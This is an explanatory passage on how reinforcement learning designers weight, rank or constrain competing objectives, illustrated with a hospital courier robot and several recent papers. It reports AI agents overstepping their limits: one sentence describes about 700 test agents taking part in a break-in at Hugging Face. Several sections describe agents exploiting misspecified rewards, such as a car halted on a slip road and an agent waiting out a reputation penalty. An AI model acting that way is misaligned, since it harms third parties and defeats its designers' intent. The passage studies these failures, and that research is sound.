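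Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to improve the learning signal while keeping the shared aim. During training, their method estimates how well the team would have done if one agent had acted differently and the others had acted the same. The difference is that agent's credit. They calculate credit separately for each of the team's objectives, so an agent that helps with speed but harms safety gets positive credit for speed and negative credit for safety. In a simple simulated world, their method found better trade-offs between objectives than the methods they compared it with.

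### Considerate robots in the wrong corridors

Better credit assignment doesn't help when the equilibrium is bad, and concern for others can create a bad equilibrium that selfish agents wouldn't have. Suppose two robots have to cross a building that has two corridors, A and B. One robot starts near A and far from B, and the other starts near B and far from A. Crossing a corridor takes 2 minutes if one robot uses it and 4 minutes each if both do. Reaching the far corridor takes an extra 3 minutes. The table gives the time in minutes for the robot near A, then for the robot near B.

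| | B uses its near corridor | B uses its far corridor |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its near corridor | 2, 2 | 4, 7 |
| A uses its far corridor | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

A robot that minimises only its own time always uses its near corridor, since 2 minutes is less than 7 and 4 is less than 5. Two selfish robots therefore take 4 minutes in total, the lowest possible total.

Now suppose each robot counts the other's minutes as much as its own, and both start with the far corridors. They take 10 minutes in total. If A alone switches to its near corridor, it saves a minute but delays B by two. The total rises to 11, so A doesn't switch, and neither does B, for the same reason. Both robots keep using the far corridors to avoid delaying each other, although they would save 6 minutes in total if they switched together.

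This happens whenever a robot gives the other's time more than half the weight of its own. A second, worse equilibrium then appears, but the good outcome is still an equilibrium at every weight, so considerate robots that start in their near corridors will stay there.

Economists and computer scientists use two ratios to compare equilibria with the best possible outcome. The price of stability is the ratio for the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is the ratio for the worst. For the two robots, both ratios are 1 when each robot puts a weight below one half on the other's time. Above one half, the price of stability is still 1, but the price of anarchy is 10/4, or 2.5.

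The corridors are a small congestion game, a game in which a route becomes slower as more players use it. Several groups have modeled altruism in such games with slightly different formulas. As Apt and Schäfer describe them, Caragiannis and colleagues give a player's own cost a weight of 1 − δ and everybody else's a weight of δ, while Chen and colleagues give the player's own cost a weight of 1 − γ and the total cost, which includes the player's own, a weight of γ. The robots get their second equilibrium when δ is above 1/3 or γ is above 1/2. At both thresholds, a robot gives the others' costs half as much weight as its own. A designer who uses a weight from one formula in the other will get a different agent.

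Chen and colleagues also prove that, when delays grow in proportion to traffic, the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + γ). This limit falls from 2 for selfish players to 1 for fully altruistic ones, but it applies only to the best equilibrium, which agents may not reach.

The selfishness level has the same limitation. Apt and Schäfer note that once the best outcome is an equilibrium at some α, it remains one at every larger α. For the robots, it is an equilibrium from α = 0 onwards, so the measure does not reveal the second equilibrium. Willis and colleagues' guarantee that equal sharing is always enough applies only where cooperation raises the total whatever the others do. Here, a robot that moves to its near corridor alone lowers the total, so the guarantee does not apply.

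The four cleaners in the river game could have been stuck for either of two reasons. If one of them could have raised the total reward by moving to the orchard alone, they had a learning problem. If the total would have risen only when two moved at once, they were in a bad equilibrium, like the robots. A designer can check by training one agent further while holding the others fixed. If that agent finds an improvement, the group has a learning problem.

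### Different weights for different agents

So far, all the agents in a group have had the same weights. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which no single set of weights is good enough.

Two agents each choose a position on a line. The team does best if the first agent stands at +1/2 and the second at −1/2. Each agent's reward is the team's reward plus a weighted sum of two guiding rewards, one for being near +1 and the other for being near −1, with weights that add up to 1. The agents can't remove the random variation in their positions, so the highest possible team return is −3/2.

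If α₁ and α₂ are the weights that the two agents put on being near +1, the distance between them at the equilibrium is

d = 1/2 + α₁ − α₂

When both agents have the same weights, α₁ and α₂ cancel, so the distance between the agents is always 1/2, half of what the team needs. Changing the shared weights moves both agents in the same direction. The designer's best option is to set both weights to 1/2, which keeps the agents centred on zero.

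| Weight on being near +1: first agent, second agent | Positions | Team return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | +1/4, −1/4 | −25/16 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | +1/2, −1/2 | −3/2 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 0 | −7/4 |

With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the agents reach the best possible positions. If the designer swaps the two agents' weights, both end up at zero, and the team does worse than with the best shared weights. The weights are equally varied and have the same average in both cases, so variety helps only if each agent's weights suit its part in the task.

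The agents end up in these positions because of their rewards, not because they fail to learn. Wang and colleagues prove that, with small enough learning steps, the agents reach these positions from any starting point. If the designer dropped the guiding rewards and gave both agents only the team's reward, they would also reach +1/2 and −1/2. Designers add guiding rewards because a real team reward is often rare, perhaps given only at the end of a successful run, and agents have little to learn from before then. But a reward that makes learning easier can also move the equilibrium.

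Wang and colleagues, like Xia and Herrmann, let agents learn how much weight to give each objective, while the designer judges the team by a fixed standard. In a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, Wang and colleagues' agents learned to prefer different landmarks and succeeded every time. The best of three standard methods, all of which weighted the objectives equally, succeeded 80% of the time.

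The benefit was less clear at a simulated road junction without traffic lights. Cars from the north and east started with somewhat more weight on efficiency, and cars from the south and west with more on safety. When the method also kept the two groups' weights apart, 23.3% of cars collided, compared with 32.1% with a standard method that didn't adapt the weights. But the number of cars that got through fell from 1,674 to 1,192 an hour, and the results varied widely over the three training runs. Without the rule that kept the weights apart, the method did about as well as the standard one.

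## Can the right weights be found by tuning or by calculation?

Most designers set weights by trial and error, like the driving researchers who described their methods to Knox and colleagues. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom said they had arrived at their latest reward this way.

If the hospital courier behaves well at s = 5, the designer has learned that this reward works with one learning method in one building. Booth and colleagues tested how well such results generalize.

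### Tuning on a small grid

The test world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and the agent should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would describe the task exactly, but designers often add a reward for drinking because it helps the agent learn faster.

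Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. When they lowered only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards again, the two rankings barely correlated (0.07). With one reward, agents went without hunger for between 5,000 and 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps at the higher discount factor, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 at the lower one. Because the count covers all of training, it favours rewards that agents learn from quickly, so a reward can drop in the ranking even if its optimal policy stays the same.

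In a second experiment, thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning method and its settings. They tried about four rewards each. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards had an optimal policy that solved the task, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Staying there earns 0.3 at most steps, while an agent that leaves to eat will eventually have to walk back hungry and thirsty, losing 1 at every step. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards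 add up over a run.

These sessions lasted one hour and used a toy problem. Researchers have since tried to give people better information while they tune, such as the alignment score that helped practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' spacecraft experiment. But the score depends on the preferences people enter, and Muslimani and colleagues warned in 2025 that it could mislead designers if those preferences did not reflect people's real beliefs.

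### A better agent can break a tuned reward

Even a reward that passes every test may fail when the agent improves. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty rewards and varied the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. One of the four was the case in which the penalty for changing lanes was too small.

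The clearest example of a sudden switch comes from a reward that measured the average speed of traffic when it should have measured the average journey time. Smaller networks let a car join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the motorway traffic kept its speed but the people in the stopped car never completed their journey.

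The same thing could happen to the courier at s = 6. Suppose the first training method never finds the risky plan B, so the robot follows plan A and the designer concludes that 6 is a good reward. A year later, a better training method finds plan B, and the robot's reliability falls from 95% to 60%. No test of the first robot could have revealed this problem.

Comparing the faulty reward with the true one in ordinary tests may not help either, because the two were strongly correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new policy with an older, trusted one and raising an alarm if the new policy's behaviour looks unusual.

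These experiments date from 2022, and agents have since become far more capable. A more capable agent is more likely to find whatever policy earns the most reward, so a weight chosen by trial and error needs retesting whenever the agent changes.

### Calculating a weight

If the designer knows the environment well enough, it is possible to calculate a weight instead. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proposed this in 2021 for social objectives that should come before the agent's own. In their approach, "ethical embedding", the agent's reward is

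R = R_own + w·R_ethical

and the designer looks for the smallest w at which every optimal policy is also the best possible on the ethical objective. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses the same kind of weighted sum. The team's usual test, according to Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, is a "public civility game". Rubbish blocks an agent's path, and the agent should take it to a bin rather than throw it at somebody else.

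Suppose the robot courier has one parcel to deliver and three possible routes. R_own is 1 for a delivery, and R_ethical is −1 for each patient's bed the courier delays on the way.

| Route | Reliability | Beds held up per run | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 95% | 0.50 | w is below 0.125 |
| Back corridor | 90% | 0.10 | w is between 0.125 and 3 |
| Service tunnel | 60% | 0 | w is above 3 |

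The designer first works out which policies are optimal for some value of w. Here, all three are. The designer then finds the policy with the best ethical return, choosing the most reliable if several tie. In this case, that is the tunnel. Finally, the designer solves for the weight at which the tunnel overtakes each of the other policies. The tunnel's expected return is 0.60 whatever w is. The main corridor's is 0.95 − 0.50w, so the tunnel overtakes it at w = 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. The back corridor's is 0.90 − 0.10w, so the tunnel overtakes it at w = 0.30/0.10 = 3.

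The weight has to be above the larger of these two numbers. At exactly 3, the back corridor is still as good as the tunnel, so the designer might choose 3.01.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some finite weight is always large enough. There are then finitely many policies that always do the same thing in the same state, and it is enough to compare these. Among those that fall short of the best ethical return, even the closest falls short by some positive amount, which is 0.10 in the example. The policies' returns on the agent's own objective also differ by a limited amount, here at most 0.35. Any w above 0.35/0.10 = 3.5 is therefore sufficient, though a slightly smaller weight would also work. With infinitely many policies, the gap may shrink to nothing, as it did for the villager who could always take a little less extra wood, and then there may be no finite weight that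 works.

The size of the original penalty doesn't affect the result, because if the designer doubled the penalty for each bed, the calculation would halve the weight. Neufeld similarly reports that the method worked regardless of the size of the punishment in a version of Pac-Man where the agent must not eat ghosts, although eating them scores points.

### What the calculated weight costs

With w = 3.01, the courier gives up 30 percentage points of reliability to avoid holding up one bed in every ten runs. Many hospitals would rather it used the back corridor. If the tunnel were only 1% reliable, the calculation would give a weight of 8.9, and the courier would still take the tunnel. Because the method puts no limit on how much the agent may lose on its own objective, it is suitable only when the ethical objective should always come first.

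The required weight also depends on the building. Suppose the hospital widens the back corridor, so that a robot there holds up only 0.01 beds per run, a tenth as many as before. The tunnel is now optimal only if w is above 0.30/0.01 = 30, ten times the old threshold. A robot that still has w = 3.01 will switch to the back corridor. This is probably an improvement, but the robot no longer has the best possible ethical return, which the calculation was supposed to guarantee.

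A large weight also magnifies any mistake in R_ethical. If the robot's sensors can't tell occupied beds from empty ones, it will give up deliveries to keep out of the way of empty beds. If R_ethical also gives 1 for every piece of litter the robot picks up, the ethically best policy may be to collect litter all day.

The right ethical reward can be hard to write down, even for familiar rules. Neufeld's example is a driver who must not go through a red light but may turn right at one when it is safe. For an automated vehicle, someone has to specify that turning right counts as going through the light, that the permission overrides the ban, and what "safe" means. In Neufeld's method, a theorem prover checks each action against written rules, and the agent receives a penalty when the action breaks them.

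Some duties also conflict with each other. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. It should not push anyone off the bridge, and it should rescue anyone who is drowning. If it can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody else into the water, a single ethical reward must already assign a size to each duty. Calculating w does not help set those sizes. Dargasz's robot instead learns from a judge's feedback which duty takes precedence.

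### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose the courier could also go through a courtyard, where its reliability is 70% and it holds up 0.05 beds per run. This route is a reasonable compromise because it is more reliable than the tunnel and holds up fewer beds than the back corridor. Its expected return, 0.70 − 0.05w, is higher than the back corridor's only if w is above 4 and higher than the tunnel's only if w is below 2, so no value of w makes the courtyard optimal.

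If we plot each route's reliability against the number of beds it holds up and draw a straight line from the back corridor to the tunnel, the courtyard lies below the line. At 0.05 beds, the line is at 75% and the courtyard is at 70%. The convex hull of the points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) point out in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that, for any fixed weights, the best policies lie on the edge of this hull. Trying more weights therefore cannot find a policy inside it.

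This matters less if the robot may choose at random. A robot that tossed a coin each morning to choose between the back corridor and the tunnel would average 75% reliability and 0.05 held-up beds, which is better than the courtyard. But no weight makes that coin toss the single best choice. At w = 3, all mixtures of the two routes score the same, and at any other weight, the robot never mixes them. The coin toss is also better only on average, and the hospital may care about what happens in each run.

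### Averages can hide bad runs

Two agents might each break a rule once per run on average. One breaks it exactly once in every run, while the other breaks it ten times in one run out of ten and never in the rest. If both earn 34 points per run on their task, any weighted sum gives them the same average score.

Singh and colleagues use a score that can distinguish the two agents. They set a budget of violations for each run. Within the budget, the agent's score is its task return minus a small penalty for each violation. Once it exceeds the budget, its task return counts for almost nothing, and the penalties still apply. With a budget of one and a penalty of 1, the first agent scores 34 − 1 = 33 in every run. The second scores 34 in nine runs and about −10 in the tenth, for an average of 29.6.

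The result here depends on scoring each run before averaging. If we averaged the second agent's runs first, they would come to 34 points and one violation, and the agent would score 33 as well. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

To train an agent on this score, Singh and colleagues reward it at each step for the change in the score of its run so far. These changes add up exactly to the score of the whole run only if rewards are not discounted. They mostly used a discount factor of 0.99, which they estimate could distort returns by up to 3 or 4 points. The agent also has to see its own running totals, because whether another violation is acceptable depends on how many it has already committed.

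The study compared four training methods in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. The first method used a fixed penalty, and in some versions the run ended after too many violations. The second used a weighted sum, tested with five different weights. The third adjusted the weight automatically to keep the average number of violations below a limit, and the fourth used the budget for each run. There were 183 training runs of a billion steps each. In the main test, killing a harmless creature was a violation, and an agent with no such rule killed at least one in 95% of its runs.

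On averages, the methods were practically equivalent. Each could reach about the same mean return for a given rate of violations, and avoiding nearly all killing cost each of them 5 or 6 points out of 37. The differences appeared in single runs:

| Training objective | Mean return | Runs with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per run | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
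| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last row exaggerates the advantage of the budget. A kill was worth about 2.5 points to the agent, and this weighted sum subtracted only 1, so the agent still gained from killing. Agents with the weighted sum killed nearly twice as often overall as those with the budget, which explains some of the difference between their worst runs. The comparison with the limit on the average is fairer, because both sets of agents killed at about the same rate. The budget still did better, but only 1.3% of runs with the limit on the average had more than one kill.

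The gap was larger in a second test, where the violation was cutting too much wood. Agents with the budget committed more than one violation in 10% of runs, compared with 55% for agents with a limit on the average. However, one of the three training runs behind some of these results collapsed.

The budget can also create a perverse incentive. A courier that had accidentally held up two beds would gain almost nothing by delivering its parcel, so it might as well stop. A designer also still has to choose the budget and the charge. Singh and colleagues instead tried learning the score from pairs of runs, which they ranked by their own rule. In a third test, none of the ranked runs contained more than one violation, and the learned score rated three violations as better than one.

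They recommend a budget for each run only when good conduct in one run can't make up for harm in another. For something like electricity use, the average across runs is the right measure. The average might also suit the courier's small delays to staff in corridors, but holding up a patient on the way to surgery needs a budget for each run.

### Making past conduct count

Another approach is to reduce the agent's task reward after it misbehaves. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a "reputation" between 0 and 1, which drops at once when the agent breaks a social norm and recovers gradually while it behaves well. The agent receives its task reward multiplied by its reputation. If the reward is negative, the multiplier is 2 minus the reputation, so an agent with a reputation of 0 loses twice as much as one with a reputation of 1.

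The penalty for losing reputation scales with the task rewards. If the designer makes every task reward ten times larger, this penalty stays just as important, whereas a fixed penalty would become relatively unimportant. The designer still has to choose a number α, which determines how quickly the reputation recovers. A reputation of zero takes 4 well-behaved steps to recover fully when α is 10, and 45 steps when α is 0.1.

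Varys and colleagues illustrate the effect of α with three paths to a goal worth 100. The norms forbid crossing a lawn that lies on the shortest path. Another path crosses less of the lawn, and the longest avoids it.

| α | Steps to recover | Shortest path | Middle path | Path around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

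Lowering α never changes the return of the path around the lawn. Varys and colleagues therefore suggest lowering α until that path becomes optimal, and they conclude that 1.2 is low enough here. But the table covers only three paths. An agent could cross the lawn by the shortest path, walk back and forth for six extra moves until its reputation recovered, and only then step onto the goal. With their formulas and α = 1, this path has a return of about 70, compared with 67 for going around. A lower α would make the waiting no longer worthwhile, but a designer who compared only the three paths would stop lowering α too early.

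They also tested the method on a simulated road junction, where the agent was meant to drive legally and to accelerate and brake like other drivers. The simulator replaced any dangerous or illegal speed with the nearest permitted one. With only these rules, the car accelerated very abruptly and crossed in about 150 time steps, while the simulated human drivers took 217 to 225. With the reputation added, the car took about 200 steps at α = 10 and α = 0.5, and 225 at α = 0.1, where a statistical test could not distinguish its driving from the human examples. When the agent had only the learned norms and no enforced rules, it drove through the junction without giving way.

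The human drivers were simulated, so the test shows only that the agent can match a given pattern of driving. Varys and colleagues found α by trying three values. This is still trial and error, though α has a clearer meaning than most weights.

### Learning the trade-off from what gets rewarded

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what would happen if nobody chose a weight and the environment selected among agents instead. In their mathematical model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took that action reproduce, and the others disappear.

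Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct 20% of the time. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does so, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the long-run growth rate of the group is

log m + 0.8·log f + 0.2·log(1 − f)

where m is the number of new copies each successful one leaves. This is highest at f = 0.8, so the copies do best as a group when they choose each action as often as the environment rewards it. With m = 2, the group then grows by about 21% per generation in the long run. With f = 0.95, it grows by only about 5%.

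Brennan and colleagues use this model to compare three kinds of agent. The first, which always chooses the task, does best in a test environment that rewards nothing else, but dies out in one that sometimes rewards conduct. They relate this to an incident in 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They add that the evidence does not establish how those agents acquired their behaviour.

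The second kind of agent gives fixed weights to the task and to conduct. The higher the task's weighted score, the more often the agent chooses it. As the task becomes more valuable, the probability of choosing it approaches 1, even where people never reward that choice. A courier with fixed weights would delay any number of beds for a valuable enough parcel.

The third kind counts how often each action has been rewarded in each situation. Suppose it starts as if it had seen one reward for each action, and people then reward conduct 20 times in a row. It now chooses the task 1/22 of the time, or about 5%. If it then moves to a test environment that rewards only the task, that share rises to 6/27, or 22%, after five rewards and to 50% after twenty. If people had rewarded conduct 40 times at the start, reaching 50% would take 40 task rewards. Longer experience with people therefore protects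 the agent for longer, but violations become more common well before the share reaches 50%. An agent that remembered only its last 20 rewards would choose the task 95% of the time after twenty task rewards, however long its earlier experience had been.

The result that copies should match the frequency of rewards depends on all of them facing the same verdict. If each copy faced a separate verdict, always choosing the task would be best for the group too. Matching would also be a strange aim for the hospital's couriers. If staff approve of holding up a bed in 80% of cases, their approval probably depends on something about the parcel or the patient. A robot that could observe this should use it to decide, instead of holding up beds in a random 80% of cases.

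Brennan and colleagues also tested the idea on small neural networks, but say this does not show that deployed language models learn the same way. And learning from rewards can only reproduce what the environment rewards. If staff praised fast deliveries and never noticed the beds waiting in the corridor, the couriers would learn to hold up beds.

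## Can strict priorities or constraints replace weights?

A designer who can't find a good weight can try ranking the objectives instead. Under a strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents a learning method for such priorities, gives the usual argument for them, that weighted sums need extensive tuning and a lot of knowledge about the task.

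If reliability takes strict priority, the hospital courier robot follows plan A however large the reward for the other ward's parcel is, because plan A is 95% reliable and plan B is only 60% reliable. Renovating the old wing doesn't change the robot's choice, because it raises plan B's reliability only to 80%.

In automated planning, the second objective is usually to minimise a cost. In their example of climbing Everest, Kolobov and colleagues minimise the expected cost among the policies most likely to reach the goal. Versions of this rule differ in which costs they count. The version that Freire and Delgado analyse counts only the cost of successful runs, so if a courier blocked a corridor for an hour and then broke down, the blockage would not count. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes another version, which also counts the cost that a failing run incurs before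 the goal becomes unreachable.

### Ten kilometres to the bridge

Freire and Delgado's river problem also shows how much an agent can give up to satisfy a strict priority. In a larger version of the problem, a person can either walk up to 9,999 metres along the bank, away from the waterfall, and then swim across, or walk 10,000 metres to the safe bridge. Each stroke moves the swimmer one square towards the far bank with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the current carries them one square towards the waterfall.

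Suppose the swimmer needs five successful strokes to cross and starts 20 squares above the waterfall. The swimmer goes over only after slipping 20 times before completing the fifth successful stroke, and the chance of that is about 1 in 21 billion. An agent that gives strict priority to avoiding the waterfall still walks ten kilometres to the bridge to avoid that risk.

Their Theorem 1 generalizes the point. For any extra cost L, however large, and any difference in reliability δ, however small, there is a problem in which the agent accepts more than L in extra cost for a gain in reliability of less than δ. The proof uses two actions. One always reaches the goal and costs more than L + 1, while the other costs 1 and reaches the goal with a probability above 1 − δ. In the hospital, the robot would hold up a corridor full of patients for an hour to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to a box of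 bandages.

A weighted sum lets a large enough benefit to others make up for any loss of reliability, while a strict priority on reliability rules this out for even the smallest loss. Most hospitals would want something in between.

### A bonus for success

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each run a utility based on its total cost C, plus a bonus K if the run reaches the goal:

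U = u(C) + K for a success

U = u(C) for a failure

The function u falls as the cost C rises, but stays between a minimum U_min and a maximum U_max. In the experiments, u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which is 1 when there is no cost and approaches 0 as the cost grows.

The bonus can be large enough to rank every success above every failure. The worst possible success has a utility of at least U_min + K, and the best possible failure has a utility of at most U_max. Every success therefore ranks higher if U_min + K > U_max, which is the same as

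K > U_max − U_min

This is the paper's Theorem 6. The exponential function has a range of 1, so any K above 1 is enough. K = 1 also works, because u never reaches 0 at a finite cost. The condition doesn't depend on the building, whereas a fixed penalty for dead ends that works in one building can fail in another.

The condition can be this simple only because u is bounded, but a bounded u barely penalizes further increases in C once C is large. If C is the number of minutes for which the robot delays other people, the first ten minutes lower its utility by 0.63, the next ten by 0.23, and everything after the first hour by less than 0.003 in total, so a robot that has already delayed people for an hour has almost no reason to avoid delaying them for another.

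Ignoring the condition can reverse a priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets, while any other idea earns one point for each criterion it meets of either kind. As printed, the formula gives 5 points to an idea that meets all five primary criteria, but 7 to one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones. Giving five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would have preserved the priority, because the secondary criteria could add at most 4 points, less than one primary criterion is worth.

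### How much reliability the bonus protects

Ranking every success above every failure doesn't mean choosing the most reliable policy, because a policy leads to successes on some runs and failures on others. Let policy 1 succeed with probability P₁ and policy 2 with a lower probability P₂, and let u range from 0 to 1. In the worst case for policy 1, its successes are so costly that u is close to 0, and its expected utility is K·P₁. In the best case for policy 2, its successes cost nothing, and its expected utility is P₂(1 + K). An agent can therefore prefer policy 2 only if

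P₂/P₁ > K/(K + 1)

This is Theorem 7 for a range of 1. In general, the right-hand side is K/(U_max − U_min + K). With K = 1 and a range of 1, it is one half, so the less reliable policy may be only half as reliable as one that always succeeds (Corollary 1). For example, a courier that always succeeds but causes an hour's delay has an expected utility of about 1.002. A courier that succeeds 51% of the time and delays nobody when it does has an expected utility of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so it ranks higher.

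| K (range of u = 1) | Lowest reliability the agent may choose when a certain policy exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 89 | 98.9% |
| 499 | 99.8% |

Freire and Delgado compare a policy that has a reliability of 0.90 and a cost of 1,000 with one that has a reliability of 0.89 and a cost of 1. To guarantee that the agent chooses the first, the designer needs K/(K + 1) to be at least 0.89/0.90. Multiplying out gives 0.90K ≥ 0.89K + 0.89, so K must be at least 89. The costs don't appear in this calculation, so the agent would still choose the first policy if it cost a million. But if the reliabilities were 0.900 and 0.899, K would have to be at least 899, and no finite K makes the agent choose the most reliable policy in every problem.

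A designer can therefore choose K by deciding what share of the best achievable reliability the agent must keep. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and must be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998, and staying at home never succeeds. A strict priority on reliability makes the traveller leave now and wait at the airport. If the agent must keep at least 99.8% of the best reliability, it may choose either departure but can't stay at home. Of the trade-off criteria the paper reviews, only GUBS and one other can guarantee a share above zero.

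The guarantee assumes that a failed run goes on incurring penalties for ever, so that u falls to 0, but a courier robot whose battery runs out in a cupboard may stop incurring them. At K = 1, a robot that delays nobody and succeeds 10% of the time then has an expected utility of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is more than the 1.05 of a robot that always succeeds but causes half an hour's delay. In such cases, the guarantee only limits the loss of reliability to 1/K, so K would have to be 100 to ensure that a reliability of 0.90 is preferred to one of 0.89.

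The designer also has to choose how fast u falls. In the earlier example, the courier could take a safe route that used 12 minutes of other people's time or a risky route that used 2 minutes but failed 5% of the time. With K = 1, the courier takes the risky route if u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and the safe route if u(C) = e^(−0.01C). So GUBS still contains an exchange rate, although K limits how much reliability the agent can lose if that rate is badly chosen.

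The same robot may also make different choices in the same place. With e^(−0.1C), it takes the risky route at the start of a run but the safe one after delaying people by 23 minutes, because further minutes then matter less to it than the risk of failure. Its policy must therefore track past costs. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (2019) warns that such a policy may be too large to store or have no finite description, and proves that a finite description exists when u is exponential.

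Freire and Delgado tried 83 values of K between 0 and 30 on the simulated river, five squares wide and 100 long, where they had tested penalties and discounting. At K = 1, the theory guarantees only 50% reliability, but the best policy crossed the river more than 96% of the time in each of three currents. In the two weaker currents, GUBS offered about the same trade-off between cost and reliability as a dead-end penalty or discounting. In the strongest, it was less reliable for the same average cost, although a u that fell more slowly improved the result. The main advantage of GUBS is that the designer can choose K before seeing the river.

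### Priority with slack

Another way to soften a strict priority is to let the agent give up a stated amount of the first objective. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) calls this amount slack. Its example is a car that should keep journeys short and drive itself for as much of the time as possible. With some slack on journey time, the car can choose a slightly longer road on which it needs less help from the driver.

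The courier robot that holds up patients' beds can take three routes: the main corridor (95% reliable, 0.50 beds held up per run), the back corridor (90%, 0.10 beds) and the service tunnel (60%, none). If reliability has strict priority, the robot uses the main corridor. With a slack of five percentage points, it can choose the route that holds up the fewest beds among those at least 90% reliable. It then takes the back corridor and holds up a fifth as many beds. Under ethical embedding, which put the beds first, it took the tunnel.

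Slack is also useful because exact ties are rare when an agent estimates reliability from experience. A robot would need roughly 380,000 runs on each of two routes to tell a 95.0% success rate from a 95.1% one. With fewer runs, a robot following a strict priority chooses mostly on random variation in its estimates, and the second objective rarely affects the choice. Slack lets the robot ignore such small differences.

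Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) describe a case close to the courier's. Their agent puts its assigned task first and uses slack to reduce harmful side effects that its designers didn't foresee. It learns a penalty for these side effects from feedback while it works. They report that the method reduced the harm in tests on three simulated tasks.

Within the slack, however, the robot ignores reliability. If the back corridor held up 0.49 beds instead of 0.10, the robot would still give up five points of reliability to hold up one fewer bed per hundred runs. The choice can also depend on a route that the robot never takes. Suppose the hospital opens a new corridor that is 97% reliable but holds up 0.60 beds. The lowest permitted reliability rises from 90% to 92%, which rules out the back corridor. The robot now takes the main corridor, which holds up fewer beds than the new one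 but five times as many as the back corridor.

The effect of slack also depends on whether it applies to a whole run or to each decision. The algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action whose value on the first objective is within a tolerance ε of the best, then chooses among those actions on the next objective. If the courier can give up one percentage point at each of 20 decisions, it might lose 20 points over the run. A designer who wants to lose at most five points in total can allow a quarter of a point per decision.

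### A minimum reliability

A constraint makes the limit absolute. The designer might ask the courier to maximise its expected social reward while keeping reliability at 0.9 or higher. Of the three corridors, the courier would again choose the back one.

With only plans A and B, the robot does best by mixing them, because plan A never delivers the other ward's parcel and plan B alone would break the constraint. If the robot follows plan B on one run in seven and plan A on the rest, its reliability is (6 × 0.95 + 0.60)/7 = 0.90, and it delivers the other ward's parcel on 8.6% of runs.

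To find this policy, a standard method turns the constraint into part of the reward. With p for reliability and q for the probability of delivering the other parcel, the agent maximises

q + λ(p − 0.9)

where λ (lambda) is the constraint's multiplier. The method raises λ while the reliability is too low and lowers it while there is reliability to spare. It settles where plans A and B score the same, because only then is a mixture of the two optimal:

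0.95λ = 0.60 + 0.60λ

This gives λ = 0.60/0.35, or about 1.71, so the robot's own parcel is worth 1.71 times as much as the other ward's. If the reward for its own parcel is 10, the reward for the other is 5.83, which is the threshold at which the courier with a weighted sum switched from plan A to plan B. There is still a weight under the constraint, but the building and the required reliability determine it, so the designer doesn't have to.

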